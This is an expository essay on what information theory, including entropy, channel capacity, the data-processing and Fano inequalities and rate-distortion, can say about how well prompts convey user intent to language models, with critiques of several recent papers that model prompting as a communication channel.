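# Prompts as communication channels: what information theory can and cannot say about conveying intent to AI systems

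## The basic ideas of information theory, applied to a simple prompt

Information theory is the branch of mathematics that measures how much one thing reveals about another and how much of a message can get through an unreliable medium. It grew out of telegraph and telephone engineering. Several researchers have since applied it to prompting, in which a person who wants something from an AI system types a short text and gets an answer that depends on how well the text specified what they wanted. How far the theory applies there depends on what its theorems state and what they assume.

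The AI systems in question are language models. A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which may be a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. To write an answer, the program picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, the founding paper of information theory, used a similar method to produce imitation English by hand. He picked a word at random from a book, opened the book at another page, read until he found the same word, wrote down the word that followed it, and then repeated the search with that new word. One sample contained "attack on an English writer that the character of this", which is nearly a sentence. A modern language model takes account of thousands of earlier tokens instead of one word, and its developers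 train it further to answer requests. A prompt is all the text or other input that the user supplies for a given response. The user's intent is what the user wants from the system in that exchange.

The definitions in this section all use one example. An office worker uses an AI system that can write eight reports: a sales report and a staffing report for each quarter of last year. The worker wants exactly one of them, and all eight are equally likely. The worker types "Write the sales report." This rules out the four staffing reports and leaves the four sales reports.

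### Shannon's scheme

Shannon's model of a communication system has five parts. An information source selects a message. A transmitter, which later writers usually call the encoder, turns the message into a signal, as a telegraph operator turns letters into dots and dashes. The channel carries the signal, and noise may alter it. A receiver, or decoder, reconstructs the message from whatever arrives. The destination is the person or thing the message was for. Shannon considered meaning irrelevant to the engineering problem. The equipment must work for whichever message the source selects from a set of possible ones.

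Warren Weaver's essay in Shannon and Weaver's *The Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1949) explains that information in this sense concerns what a sender could say more than what the sender does say. Suppose there are only two possible messages, the full text of the King James Bible and the word "Yes". The transmitter can send a 0 for the first and a 1 for the second, and either choice conveys one unit of information.

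In the office example, it is natural to treat the worker's intent as the message, putting it into words as the encoding, the typed line as the signal, and the language model as the decoder. The connection between the keyboard and the data center corrupts almost nothing, so nearly all the loss happens when the worker writes the prompt or the model interprets it. In Shannon's setting, an engineer has to accept the source and the channel as they are but can design the encoder. Here the encoder is a busy person rather than a designed system, and it is far from obvious which part of the exchange should be called the "channel".

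### Measuring what the prompt conveys

The unit is the bit. Pinkard and Waller (2022), in *A visual introduction to information theory*, explain it in terms of elimination: whoever rules out half of the probability gains exactly one bit. An outcome of probability $p$ therefore carries $\log_2(1/p)$ bits, and the average over all outcomes is the entropy. With $X$ for the intent,

$$H(X)=\sum_x p(x)\,\log_2\frac{1}{p(x)}.$$

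Eight reports, each with probability 1/8, have an entropy of 3 bits. Weaver illustrated this with three on-off relays, which together have eight settings. Equal probabilities give the highest entropy. If half of all requests were for the fourth-quarter sales report and the other seven reports shared the rest evenly, the entropy would fall to about 2.4 bits. The probabilities a receiver assigns before reading anything are called the prior, and they completely determine the entropy.

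Conditional entropy is the average uncertainty that remains about the intent once the receiver has read the prompt, $Y$:

$$H(X\mid Y)=\sum_y p(y)\sum_x p(x\mid y)\,\log_2\frac{1}{p(x\mid y)}.$$

After "Write the sales report", four reports remain at 1/4 each, which makes 2 bits. A request for the staffing report would leave the same amount, so the average is 2 bits as well. Mutual information is the difference,

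$$I(X;Y)=H(X)-H(X\mid Y)=3-2=1\text{ bit},$$

or, in the words of *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025), "the reduction in the uncertainty of X due to the knowledge of Y".

These formulas do not depend on the prompt's length. If the worker added a greeting, an apology for the short notice and a paragraph on why the report matters, the prompt would still convey one bit about the intent, as long as none of the additions bore on the topic or the quarter. Varying the wording does not add information about the intent either. Suppose the worker chooses at random between "sales report" and "revenue report", and likewise between two synonyms for staffing. There are now four equally likely prompts, so the prompt has an entropy of 2 bits, but one of those bits reflects only the random choice of synonym. Calculating the mutual information from the prompt's entropy gives the same result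 as before: $I(X;Y)=H(Y)-H(Y\mid X)=2-1=1$. Pinkard and Waller make the general point that the useful part of a signal and its irrelevant randomness are both measurable in bits, but only the useful part matters to a receiver.

Information theory also distinguishes between noise, where one input can produce different outputs, and ambiguity, where different inputs produce the same output. Everyday talk of "noise" covers both. A noisy channel can preserve all the information if the outputs of one input never overlap with those of another, which is why the synonyms are harmless. A channel with no noise can still lose a great deal if several inputs lead to the same output, as in the office prompt, where four different intents produce the same sentence.

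Shannon called the remaining uncertainty "equivocation" and subtracted it, rather than just the error count, from the information the source produces, because the recipient does not know which digits are wrong. A line that carries 1,000 binary digits a second and gets 1 in 100 wrong therefore conveys 919 bits a second, not 990. If the line were so bad that the output had nothing to do with the input, half the digits would still match by chance, so subtracting only the errors would give a rate of 500 bits a second even though the line conveyed no information. Shannon also proved that the equivocation equals the extra information that an observer who saw both ends would have to supply to correct the errors. For the office worker, that is 2 bits, enough to identify one quarter out of four.

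### Capacity, and what the coding theorem requires

A channel, mathematically, is nothing more than a rule that gives the probability of each received signal for each signal sent, $p(y\mid x)$. How much information passes through it depends on the rule and also on how often the sender uses each input. The channel capacity is the most that can pass when the rule stays fixed and only the input frequencies vary:

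$$C=\max_{p(x)} I(X;Y).$$

If the company replaces the text box with two buttons, "sales" and "staffing", and they work perfectly, the capacity is 1 bit per press. If nine presses in ten are for sales, each press conveys only about 0.47 bits on average, but the capacity is still 1. If bad wiring swaps the buttons one time in five, the capacity drops to about 0.28. Installing eight buttons that work perfectly would create a new channel with a capacity of 3 bits per press, rather than make better use of the old one.

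The last case matters for prompts. Suppose the channel includes the worker's writing habits, so that $p(y\mid x)$ describes which sentence the worker types for each intent. Then a worker who learns to write "sales, third quarter" has changed the channel, and the capacity calculated for the old habits doesn't limit the new ones. A figure for "the capacity of a prompt" is therefore well defined only if its author says what stays fixed.

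Capacity matters because of the noisy-channel coding theorem. If a source produces information at a rate below the capacity, some encoding can make the frequency of errors as small as one likes. If the rate is above the capacity, no encoding can do this, and the uncertainty that remains is at least the excess of the rate over the capacity. The first result was surprising because repetition, the obvious way to reduce errors, drives them toward zero only by driving the rate toward zero too. Shannon showed that encoding many messages together as one long block makes errors rare without forcing the rate toward zero.

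A code that Shannon took from Richard Hamming shows how extra symbols let a receiver correct errors. The channel carries binary symbols in blocks of seven, and the noise either leaves a block alone or flips exactly one symbol, with all eight outcomes equally likely. Four symbols in each block carry the message. The sender sets the other three so that three chosen groups of symbols each have an even sum. The receiver recomputes the sums and writes 0 for each even one and 1 for each odd one. Read as a binary number, these three digits give the position of the flipped symbol, or 0 if there is none. The receiver can therefore correct every error at a rate of 4/7 of a bit per symbol, which is the capacity of this channel. The code works because the sender and receiver both know the three groups in advance and the noise behaves as expected. If two symbols in a block were flipped, the receiver would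 identify the wrong symbol as the error.

The general theorem has conditions of the same sort, and they are demanding:

- The sender uses the channel many times and encodes in long blocks. The theorem describes a limit, and at a given error rate the shortfall from capacity shrinks only with the square root of the block length.
- Sender and receiver share a code, designed as a pair before any message goes out. The proof shows that good codes exist without showing how to build them, and engineers took several decades to find practical ones that come close.
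- The statistics are known. Shannon assumed a source whose long samples are all alike in their frequencies, and a channel whose noise follows a fixed law. Where the real channel departs from the one the designer had in mind, performance can collapse, an effect that Pinkard and Waller describe under the name "cliff effect".

Freitas, Harunari and Esposito (2026) point out in *Thermodynamic efficiency of communication channels* that the theorem still applies when the input frequencies are not ideal, with the actual mutual information in place of the capacity. It still requires long messages and a suitable code.

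The impossibility half requires much less. Since $C$ is by definition the largest mutual information the channel allows, even a single use leaves at least $H(X)-C$ bits of uncertainty. With or without a code, one press of a perfect two-button panel leaves at least 2 bits of uncertainty about which of eight equally likely reports is meant.

Ordinary language supplies a kind of shared code. Shannon estimated that English is roughly 50 percent redundant, counting only patterns spanning up to about eight letters, and observed that a reader can correct many wrong letters from context. So "Wrte the slaes reprot" is still understandable. But redundancy protects only the information the sender included, so it can't recover the quarter, which the worker left out of the prompt.

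### Three limits on the receiver

Could a sufficiently clever decoder make up for a vague prompt? The data-processing inequality gives one answer. Suppose that $A$ influences $B$ and $B$ influences $C$, and that $C$ depends on $A$ only by way of $B$. Then

$$I(A;C)\le I(A;B).$$

Processing a copy cannot reveal more about the original than the copy contains. If the three variables are intent, prompt and response, in that order, the response can reflect at most one bit of the worker's intent, however capable the model is. The response may still contain forty pages of information about sales, and one time in four it may, by luck, be exactly the report the worker wanted. The limit depends on the condition that no information about the intent reaches the response except through the prompt. If the system can also see that the worker has a meeting about the third quarter in an hour, then $B$ is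 the prompt together with the calendar, and the limit rises accordingly.

Fano's inequality turns a shortage of information into a minimum rate of error. Let there be $K$ equally likely alternatives, let $I$ be the mutual information in bits between the true one and the receiver's guess, and let $e$ be the chance that the guess is wrong. The uncertainty that remains after the guess is $\log_2 K-I$, and it has two components. Whether the guess is right is a yes-or-no matter, worth at most 1 bit. Which alternative was the true one, if the guess is wrong, is worth at most $\log_2 K$ bits and arises only a fraction $e$ of the time. So $\log_2 K-I\le 1+e\log_2 K$, which rearranges to

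$$e\ \ge\ 1-\frac{I+1}{\log_2 K}.$$

Scarlett and Cevher (2019) explain the intuition in *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation*. Errors can be rare only if the information revealed is close to the initial uncertainty. They value the inequality because it holds for every possible algorithm. By the data-processing inequality, we can also replace $I$ with the information in the prompt, since the guess cannot contain more. Fano's inequality dates from 1952 and is still in use. The main theorem of *Lossy communication constrains iterated learning* (2025) uses both inequalities.

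For the office prompt, the lower bound on the error rate is $1-2/3$, or one third. The actual error rate is three quarters, since the receiver has to pick one report out of four. The bound is weak because there are so few possible reports. It falls to zero once the prompt conveys 2 bits, although the receiver would still choose wrongly between the two remaining reports half the time. The bound tightens as the number of possible reports grows. With 1,024 possible reports and one bit conveyed, it is 80 percent.

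Part of the gap comes from rounding in the proof. The rest arises because the number of bits a request conveys limits the error rate but doesn't determine it. Suppose the worker dictates the exact name of the report to a speech recognizer that gets it right about 63 percent of the time and otherwise puts down one of the other seven at random. This garbled but specific request also conveys one bit, yet a receiver who takes it at face value errs only 37 percent of the time, compared with 75 percent for the clean but vague "sales report".

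The rate-distortion trade-off describes the best case for each number of bits. One first chooses a distortion measure $d(x,\hat x)$, which states how bad it is to deliver $\hat x$ to someone who wanted $x$. The rate-distortion function is then the least information that keeps the average distortion at or below a level $D$:

$$R(D)=\min_{p(\hat x\mid x)\,:\;\mathbb{E}[d(x,\hat x)]\le D} I(X;\hat X).$$

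Shannon noted that this closely mirrors capacity. To find capacity, one fixes the channel and looks for the best source, whereas here one fixes the source and looks for the channel that conveys the least information while still being accurate enough. Intuitively, cruder descriptions need fewer bits but are wrong more often. If all wrong reports are equally bad, the lowest possible error rate for the office menu is 87.5 percent with no information, about 37 percent with one bit, about 14 percent with two, and zero with three. Each additional bit reduces the error rate by less than the one before.

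These figures also show how much long blocks matter. Pressing the two-button panel once for one report leaves an error rate of 75 percent, which the receiver cannot lower. A company that sent ten thousand requests as a single batch, using ten thousand presses and a codebook at both ends, could bring the rate down close to 37 percent with the same channel and the same number of bits per request.

The choice of distortion measure can matter even more. If the worker would be happy with any sales report, the single bit in the prompt is enough. But preserving all the information does not ensure a good result. A system that received all 3 bits and always delivered the next report on the list, returning to the first after the last, would be wrong every time even though it preserved every bit of the intent.

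Shannon's engineer could measure the noise on a line, count the letters in a large sample of telegrams, and give both offices the same codebook. But the worker types one line, once, to a system that was never given a list of the things the worker might want. Which of these statements still hold when the source is a person's intent and the decoder is a language model?

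## Where authors have placed the sender, the channel and the receiver

Researchers who apply information theory to language models have located the channel in the whole path from input to output, in the people who read the output, in the model itself, or in the user. Most of them describe a capacity, or a maximum to aim for, but what that quantity measures depends on which part of the exchange they treat as the channel. For instance, a limit on how well readers understand a model's text implies nothing about how well the model understood the prompt.

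### The whole path from input to output

Song, He and colleagues (2023), in *A Communication Theory Perspective on Prompting Engineering Methods for Large Language Models*, set out to organize the techniques of prompt engineering, the craft of writing prompts that get better answers. They describe prompting as a chain:

$$X \to P_T \to P_A \to Y.$$

A template turns the input $X$ into a prompt $P_T$, the model produces an answer $P_A$, and a last step converts the answer into the output $Y$. In their running example, the input is a comment about delicious dining options nearby. The template adds "In summary, it was a … restaurant", the model fills the gap with "good", and the last step converts "good" into the label "positive". Song and colleagues define the goal of the whole system as

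$$\max_{\omega_T,\,\omega_A} I(X;Y),$$

where $\omega_T$ stands for the settings of the template step and $\omega_A$ for those of the conversion step. The model in the middle stays as it is.

Song and colleagues sort techniques by the part of the chain that each one changes. Designing a template is a kind of encoding, because it puts the request into a form the model handles well. Engineers may write templates by hand, get another model to propose them, or replace the words with soft prompts, which are strings of numbers tuned on examples. Designing the answer format is a kind of decoding, because it restricts what the model may answer or maps the model's free wording onto the labels the user needs. The remaining techniques repeat the exchange. Some send the same question through several templates and combine the results, which Song and colleagues compare to sending several copies of a message.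 If three templates yield "good", "fantastic" and "okay", the combined verdict is "positive". Others use a series of prompts, so that the model can split a hard problem into easier ones and carry each solution into the next prompt.

This is a helpful overview of the techniques, but the formula does not fit it well. In the restaurant example, $X$ is a comment. The user's intent, to get a verdict on the comment's tone, is in the template, which is the same for every comment. Something that never varies has zero entropy, so the intent contributes nothing to $I(X;Y)$, which measures only how much the output reveals about which comment came in.

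Song and colleagues also equate the maximum with capacity. But Shannon defined capacity as a maximum over input frequencies, whereas here the engineer takes the inputs as given and varies the steps around the model. If the model alone is the channel, its capacity and the entropy of the inputs are both upper limits on what any template can achieve.

The proposed goal for using several templates is to maximize the sum of the mutual information that each achieves separately. This is a problem because repeating the single best template gives the highest sum, whereas the practical reason for combining templates is that different ones make different mistakes.

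### Why a copying machine attains the maximum

The person a telegram is addressed to wants the message itself, so a line that delivers an exact copy is perfect. A line that scrambles the letters by a fixed, reversible rule is just as good, because the receiving office can undo the rule. Mutual information is as high as possible for both lines, which is the right result for a telegraph company.

A person who prompts a language model usually wants something other than the input back. Suppose a company has 1,024 different restaurant reviews, half of them favorable, and wants to know which ones are. If each review is equally likely to be the input, the input has an entropy of 10 bits. A system that labels every review correctly conveys 1 of those bits. A system that returns each review unchanged conveys all 10, and so does one that replaces each review with another according to a fixed one-to-one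 table. By the criterion of Song and colleagues, these two useless systems are optimal and the correct one is far from optimal.

Allowing only two labels rules out the copying machine, but a system that swaps the labels still conveys 1 bit, just as the system that always delivered the next report on the list lost nothing of the worker's intent. The definition writes each step as a function, so the input determines the output and the mutual information equals the entropy of the output. Maximizing it means making the outputs as varied as possible. If half the reviews happen to contain an odd number of letters, a system that labels those "positive" and the rest "negative" also reaches the maximum.

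The data-processing inequality raises a further problem for the decoding step. Converting the model's answer into a label cannot increase the information about the input, and usually reduces it, because different answers such as "good" and "fantastic" become the same label. Leaving the answer unconverted would therefore serve the stated goal best. Yet Song and colleagues value this step because it discards redundant wording and extracts the answer the user wanted.

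Letting $X$ stand for the user's intent would not be enough to repair the goal. In the office example, a response that merely repeats "Write the sales report" conveys one bit about what the worker wants, as much as any response to that prompt can. The goal still lacks a distortion measure, or some other statement of which output would be right for which intent.

Mutual information may still help in choosing among ordinary templates. In the 2024 journal version, Song and colleagues cite a finding by Sorensen and colleagues that selecting the prompt with more mutual information improved a model's performance. Such a correlation can hold when people wrote the templates in good faith and none of them copies or inverts anything, but it does not make maximum mutual information a definition of success.

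### The readers as the channel

A scrambled text is harmless only if someone can unscramble it, which suggests including the reader in the communication model. *The Semiotic Channel Principle* (Picca, 2025) includes the reader but leaves out the user's request. Semiotics is the study of signs and how people interpret them. Picca regards a language model as a machine that produces signs without intending anything by them, so the human reader has to supply the meaning. The message $M$ is the model's text. The channel is an audience together with a context, and its output is an interpretation, $J$.

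Two quantities describe this arrangement. Picca calls the entropy of the messages, $H(M)$, their "semiotic breadth". It is high when the model could write many different things. "Decipherability" is the mutual information between message and interpretation,

$$I(M;J)=H(J)-H(J\mid M),$$

and it can never exceed the breadth. A parameter $\lambda$ controls how adventurous the model is. One example is the sampling temperature, a setting that makes improbable tokens more likely as it rises. Picca hypothesizes that breadth always increases with $\lambda$, while decipherability rises to a peak and then falls as the texts become too strange for readers to agree on. The capacity is the height of that peak:

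$$C=\max_{\lambda} I_\lambda(M;J).$$

Shannon's capacity is the maximum over all possible input frequencies, but Picca's is the maximum over only those that one model produces as a single setting changes. An audience that always correctly tells an offer from a warning has a Shannon capacity of 1 bit, like the perfect two-button panel. If the model, even at its best setting, writes an offer nine times in ten, Picca's capacity is only about 0.47 bits. Picca's figure therefore depends on the model as well as the audience.

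The word "decipherability" is also misleading, because the formula can give zero for text that every reader understands perfectly. At a temperature of zero, a model may answer a given prompt with the same sentence every time, which makes the breadth zero and therefore the decipherability zero. This complicates Picca's advice that a detailed request for a 150-word launch email with a professional tone will yield more decipherable text than "Write a marketing email for new software." Readers may well agree more about each email, which lowers $H(J\mid M)$. But the emails will also resemble one another more, which lowers $H(J)$, and decipherability rises only if $H(J\mid M)$ falls by more than $H(J)$.

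Picca acknowledges that this is hard to measure, partly because the result depends on what researchers count as one interpretation. If they record only whether a reader took an email as friendly or unfriendly, decipherability cannot exceed 1 bit, whereas a scheme with forty themes allows up to 5.3 bits. Annotators also bring their own backgrounds to the work, large samples are expensive, and a coding scheme may not capture what people understood. Picca also notes that a text can be highly decipherable and false. For the office worker, there is a more basic gap. Readers could all interpret a report on the wrong quarter in the same way, and no term in the formula would reflect that the worker wanted a different quarter.

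### The model as the channel

Bai (2025), in *Forget BIT, It is All about TOKEN*, places the channel between the prompt and the reply. An encoder turns the prompt's sequence of tokens into vectors, lists of numbers that represent their meaning. The model then generates a sequence of internal states, each of which yields a token of the reply. Each new state depends on the prompt and the earlier states, so Bai calls the model a channel with state and feedback. The feedback is the model's own earlier output and does not involve the user.

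Bai proposes replacing the bit with the token as the basic unit because a token, unlike a binary digit, carries meaning. This changes what the channel carries, but the amounts of information in Bai's formulas are still logarithms of probabilities, so one can still express them in bits.

To measure the flow from prompt to reply, Bai uses directed information, which James Massey introduced in 1990 for channels with feedback. It adds up what the input reveals about each output symbol beyond what the earlier output symbols already revealed. For a prompt $S$ and reply states $U_1,\dots,U_m$,

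$$I(S\to U)=\sum_{i=1}^{m} I(S;U_i\mid U_1,\dots,U_{i-1}).$$

If a reply to the office worker begins with "Sales", that token conveys the one bit of information about the topic, and the rest of the report adds nothing more about it. Here the complete prompt comes before the reply, so by the chain rule the directed information summed over the reply's tokens equals the ordinary mutual information between prompt and reply. The two quantities differ when inputs and outputs alternate and later inputs depend on earlier outputs.

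Bai also recognizes the difference that makes the copying machine a problem, which is that classical communication aims to recover the input, while language model training aims to match the probabilities with which people continue a text. Bai therefore adapts the rate-distortion function. For the first stage of training, the adapted function gives the minimum directed information from prompt to reply that keeps the model's probabilities within a given distance of the human ones. For later training, in which a reward model scores whole replies according to human preferences, it gives the minimum that achieves a given average reward. Song and colleagues want as much information as possible to reach the output, whereas Bai looks for the minimum needed to meet a standard for a good reply. A model that copied its prompts would convey a lot of information but fail that standard, because people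 seldom continue a text by repeating it.

Yet the standard is how people in general continue a text, which leaves out the individual user's intent. Suppose people who respond to "Write the sales report" cover each quarter equally often. A model that chose a quarter at random would match them with zero distortion, but would still give the office worker the wrong report three times out of four.

Two older applications in language technology, spelling correction and machine translation, treat the text they receive as a corrupted version of another text and work out the most probable original. In *LLMs as Noisy Channels*, Ouyang, Liu and colleagues (2026) distinguish their work from this tradition. They study scaling, or how a model's performance changes with its size and the amount of text it trains on. Models that have trained for very long can get worse after further training on a new task,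 or after compression that stores their parameters with fewer digits, although the usual scaling laws predict steady improvement.

The starting point is the Shannon–Hartley theorem, which gives the capacity of a radio or telephone channel with a certain kind of random noise:

$$C=W\log_2\!\left(1+\frac{\text{signal power}}{\text{noise power}}\right),$$

where $W$ is the bandwidth, the range of frequencies available. Ouyang and colleagues put the number of parameters $N$ in the place of bandwidth and the number of training tokens $T$ in the place of signal:

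$$C=aN^{\alpha}\log_2\!\left(1+\frac{bT^{\beta}}{c(TN)^{\gamma}+dT^{\delta}+e}\right).$$

The noise has one term that depends on both model size and training length, one for errors and contradictions in the data, and a constant. If noise grows faster than signal as training continues, the capacity $C$ eventually falls. The predicted test loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts unfamiliar text, is $1/C$.

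Ouyang and colleagues tested the formula on two families of open models, Pythia and OLMo2, after adding random noise to the parameters, training the models further on mathematics, question answering or code, or compressing them. With added noise, the formula accounted for an average of 96 percent of the variation in Pythia's test loss, compared with 93 percent for the best alternative and 49 percent for one of the standard scaling laws. At the highest noise level for OLMo2, however, an earlier formula with a term for compression fit very slightly better. More impressively, the formula predicted 85 percent of the variation in the losses of a 12-billion-parameter model trained on up to 307 billion tokens, using constants fitted on Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and 180 billion training tokens. The standard laws did worse on this test than guessing the average loss.

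This is good evidence for the shape of the curve but weaker evidence that a model has a capacity in Shannon's sense, since the formula contains nine fitted constants and was not derived by maximizing mutual information. The formula also implies that loss would fall to zero with unlimited capacity, although no predictor can bring its average loss on unpredictable text below the entropy of that text. The plain-language summary of *LLMs as Noisy Channels* describes the model as a noisy radio channel between input text and output text. But neither a prompt nor a reply appears in the formula, so the capacity it defines does not limit what a user can convey in a request.

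### The user as the channel

Other authors place the bottleneck in the person. In *On the Limits of Prompt-Conditioned Language Models as General-Purpose Solvers*, Mguni, Ma and Wang (2026) describe a chain in which the user expresses a task in a prompt, the system reinterprets it, and a component solves the task. In *The Alignment Bottleneck*, Cao (2025) treats the people who give feedback during training as the channel. *Intent Signal Theory* (2026) traces what a user leaves unsaid from intent to output, and *Structured Intent as a Protocol-Like Communication Layer* (2026) offers a similar chain as an analogy.

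Mguni et al. and Cao both define capacity by fixing the source and varying how the person writes or judges, which is the reverse of Shannon's procedure. The table compares all these choices.

| Work | Source | Channel | Receiver | What is maximized | What is measured or derived |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues | Input text or data | Template, model and answer conversion | User of the output | Information between input and output, over templates and conversions | A classification of prompting techniques |
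| Picca | Model's text | Audience and context | Readers' interpretations | Information between text and interpretation, over $\lambda$ | Proposed measures of breadth and decipherability |
| Bai | Prompt | Model, with its earlier output | Generated reply | Nothing; directed information is minimized for a given closeness to human text or a given reward | Theoretical limits for training |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Training text | Model, with parameters as bandwidth | Model's output | Nothing; a fitted formula serves as capacity | Test loss of Pythia and OLMo2 models |
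| Mguni and colleagues | User's task | Prompting and the system's reinterpretation | Component that solves the task | Information between task and prompt, over permitted ways of prompting | A lower bound on error |
| Cao | Human values | Person giving feedback | System in training | Information through judgment and through expression, for a fixed source | Lower and upper bounds on error |
| *Intent Signal Theory* | Private part of the intent | Prompt | Model | Nothing | A data-processing argument about omitted intent |
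| *Structured Intent as a Protocol-Like Communication Layer* | User's intent | Prompt | Model | Nothing | Match between output and intent; no information quantities |

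## The view that limited capacity puts a floor under error

Suppose a user might want any of a thousand things but can send only ten different messages. Some messages must then stand for many wants, so a reader cannot reliably tell which one the user meant. Mguni and colleagues turn this observation into a theorem and conclude that prompting alone cannot make a language model a universal problem solver, however large the model is and however much data its developers collect. Cao had proved nearly the same inequality in 2025 for the human feedback that developers use in training. These two papers make the strongest formal case that there is a limit on what people can convey to AI systems. Their central inequalities are correct, but both papers assume a limit on the information that gets through, and neither measures it.

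### A hidden task, a prompt and a rewriting

Mguni and colleagues call the user's intent the task, $\theta$. The user knows the task and writes a prompt, $c$. The system turns the prompt into an internal version, $\hat c$, and a solver produces the answer, $y$, from that version and any material it has to work on:

$$\theta \to c \to \hat c \to y.$$

The first arrow represents how the user puts tasks into words, as the probability of each prompt given each task. The second arrow covers whatever happens to the prompt before the solving begins, such as shortening, interpretation and safety filtering. Mguni and colleagues separate interpreting from solving so that they can assume an excellent solver and work out what could still go wrong. They do not claim that a language model contains separate parts for the two. Since the solver has access to $\theta$ only through $\hat c$, the data-processing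 inequality applies, and $\hat c$ cannot contain more information about the task than the prompt does.

They also compare the exchange to cheap talk, a type of game in economics where an informed player sends a free, non-binding message to another player whose interests may differ. The comparison is meant only to give intuition, and none of the theorems assumes that the user or the system acts strategically.

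Error, in this model, is a distance between two probability distributions. Each task has an ideal distribution over answers, $P$, and the system produces a distribution $Q$. The Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$D(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_y P(y)\log\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)},$$

is zero when the two agree and grows as $Q$ gives less probability to the answers that $P$ favors. The user's loss is the average of this divergence over tasks, prompts and inputs.

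### Ten levels of pain

The paper's main example is a patient who reports pain to a system that has to choose a treatment. The true severity is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. The right intensity of treatment follows a bell curve centered on the severity, with a standard deviation $\sigma$ that reflects biological variation. The patient reports a whole number from 1 to 10, and each number covers an interval of width 0.1, so a patient whose severity lies between 0.6 and 0.7 reports a 7.

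The system does best to center its prediction on the midpoint, 0.65. For two bell curves of equal width, the divergence is the squared distance between their centers divided by $2\sigma^2$. A severity drawn at random from an interval of width $w$ has an average squared distance of $w^2/12$ from the midpoint, so the smallest possible average loss is

$$\frac{w^2/12}{2\sigma^2}=\frac{0.1^2}{24\,\sigma^2}=\frac{1}{2400\,\sigma^2}.$$

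The unit is the nat, which comes from using natural logarithms and equals about 1.44 bits. More training data would not reduce this loss, because patients with different severities send the same number.

The calculation is exact, but the floor depends on how many levels the scale has. If the patient reports a number from 1 to 100, the intervals are a tenth as wide and the loss falls a hundredfold, to $1/(240{,}000\,\sigma^2)$. In general, $n$ levels leave a loss of $1/(24n^2\sigma^2)$. A patient who can type freely can give a finer answer than the ten-point scale allows, such as "between 6 and 7, closer to 7".

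A finer scale helps only if the patient can tell neighboring levels apart. If the same pain would feel like 63 in the morning and 66 in the evening, the last digit is mostly noise, and some error will remain on any scale. That error comes from the patient's perception of pain rather than from having to put it into words.

The floor is also small in this example. If $\sigma$ is 0.1, the loss is about 0.04 nats, and the center of the system's prediction is typically off by 0.03, less than a third of the natural variation between patients. Mguni and colleagues describe the outcome as systematic miscalibration among conditions that need meaningfully different treatment, which seems too strong for errors this small.

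In the next version of the example, the patient can add a longer description and photographs. The system's internal representation is still limited in size, so it cannot capture a continuously varying severity exactly. A digital thermometer has the same limitation with temperature. The limit matters only if cases that call for different treatment end up with the same representation.

### From separated tasks to a minimum error

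The general theorem assumes a set of $K$ tasks that are equally likely within the set and together make up a share $\alpha$ of everything users want. It also assumes that no single response suits any two of these tasks. If $d_i$ is the loss when the true task is $i$, the average of $d_i$ and $d_j$ must be at least $\delta$ for any two tasks, whatever the internal version $\hat c$ is and whatever the solver does with it. The last assumption is that $\hat c$ carries at most $B$ bits about which of the $K$ tasks the user has in mind.

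The proof connects a bad answer to a mistaken identification. Imagine an observer who knows the ideal answers to all $K$ tasks, looks at the distribution of answers the solver produces, and names the task whose ideal is closest. Suppose the true task is $i$ and the observer names $j$. The solver's distribution is then at least as close to the ideal for $j$ as to the ideal for $i$, so $d_j\le d_i$, and therefore

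$$d_i\ \ge\ \tfrac12\,(d_i+d_j)\ \ge\ \delta.$$

Every misidentification thus comes with a loss of at least $\delta$, and the average loss within the set is at least $\delta$ times the observer's error rate. The observer works only from what the solver made of $\hat c$, which carries at most $B$ bits about the task, so Fano's inequality gives a minimum for that error rate. Requests outside the set cannot have a negative loss, so the overall loss $R$ is at least $\alpha$ times the loss within it:

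$$R\ \ge\ \alpha\,\delta\left[1-\frac{B+\log 2}{\log K}\right]_+ .$$

The plus sign means that a negative value counts as zero. If $B$ is in bits, the logarithms have base 2 and $\log 2$ is 1.

Telling 1,024 tasks apart takes 10 bits. If only 5 get through, the bracket is $1-6/10$, so at least 40 percent of identifications are wrong. As with the eight reports, a garbled but specific request can come close to this minimum. A clear but vague request that conveys the same 5 bits leaves 32 equally likely tasks, so it leads to the wrong one 97 percent of the time.

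Turning error rates into losses makes the bound much weaker. Suppose each of the 1,024 tasks has exactly one right answer and all the answers differ. A solver that cannot decide between two tasks does best to give each answer a probability of one half. Its loss is then 1 bit, which is the value of $\delta$. If users want nothing outside this set, the theorem guarantees a loss of at least 0.4 bits. The true minimum is 5 bits, because this measure of loss includes all the uncertainty that remains about the task.

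The theorem also does not cover the pain scale as it stands. When severity varies continuously, any finite set of exact severities has probability zero, so $\alpha$ and the floor are both zero. The theorem can be applied if we assume that severity takes one of finitely many evenly spaced levels. The strongest result comes from 31 levels and guarantees a loss of at least about $1/(56{,}000\,\sigma^2)$, less than a twentieth of the actual loss. Scarlett and Cevher describe choosing a good set of cases, in general, as "somewhat of an art". Adding more cases makes them harder to identify, but they also have to be far enough apart for a mistake to matter.

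The bound contains no term for model size or the amount of training data, which is why Mguni and colleagues say that scaling alone cannot remove the floor. But $B$ limits the information in the internal version of the prompt, and a better model may preserve more of what the user wrote. Scaling can therefore raise $B$, though never above the information in the prompt itself, unless the system has other sources, such as the earlier interactions and system memory that the paper calls support information.

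Mguni and colleagues add that longer prompts lower the floor only if the extra text helps distinguish the tasks. They suggest raising $B$ with images, external memory, structured prompts and repeated exchanges.

### Restrictions on the answer

The paper's second theorem also sets a minimum error, but it does not concern communication. Suppose a system estimates the probability that a patient needs urgent care, and a safety policy sometimes caps the estimate at 60 percent. If the right estimate is 90 percent when the cap applies, the closest permitted estimate is 60 percent, and the loss is about 0.33 bits. If this happens in one case out of five, the average loss is at least 0.065 bits.

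In general, if the best permitted answer has a loss of at least $\varepsilon$ in at least a fraction $\beta$ of cases, the average loss is at least $\beta\varepsilon$, because a system that must choose from a set of answers cannot do better than the best answer in the set. The formula contains no mutual information. The cap applies even to a system that knows the task perfectly, so a clearer description of the task does not lower this bound. In this example, however, the cap may depend on the context, and supplying missing records might lift it.

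Mguni and colleagues combine the two theorems and conclude that the loss is at least the larger of the two floors. This result therefore supports a claim about the limits of language only when the first floor is positive.

### The same inequality for human feedback

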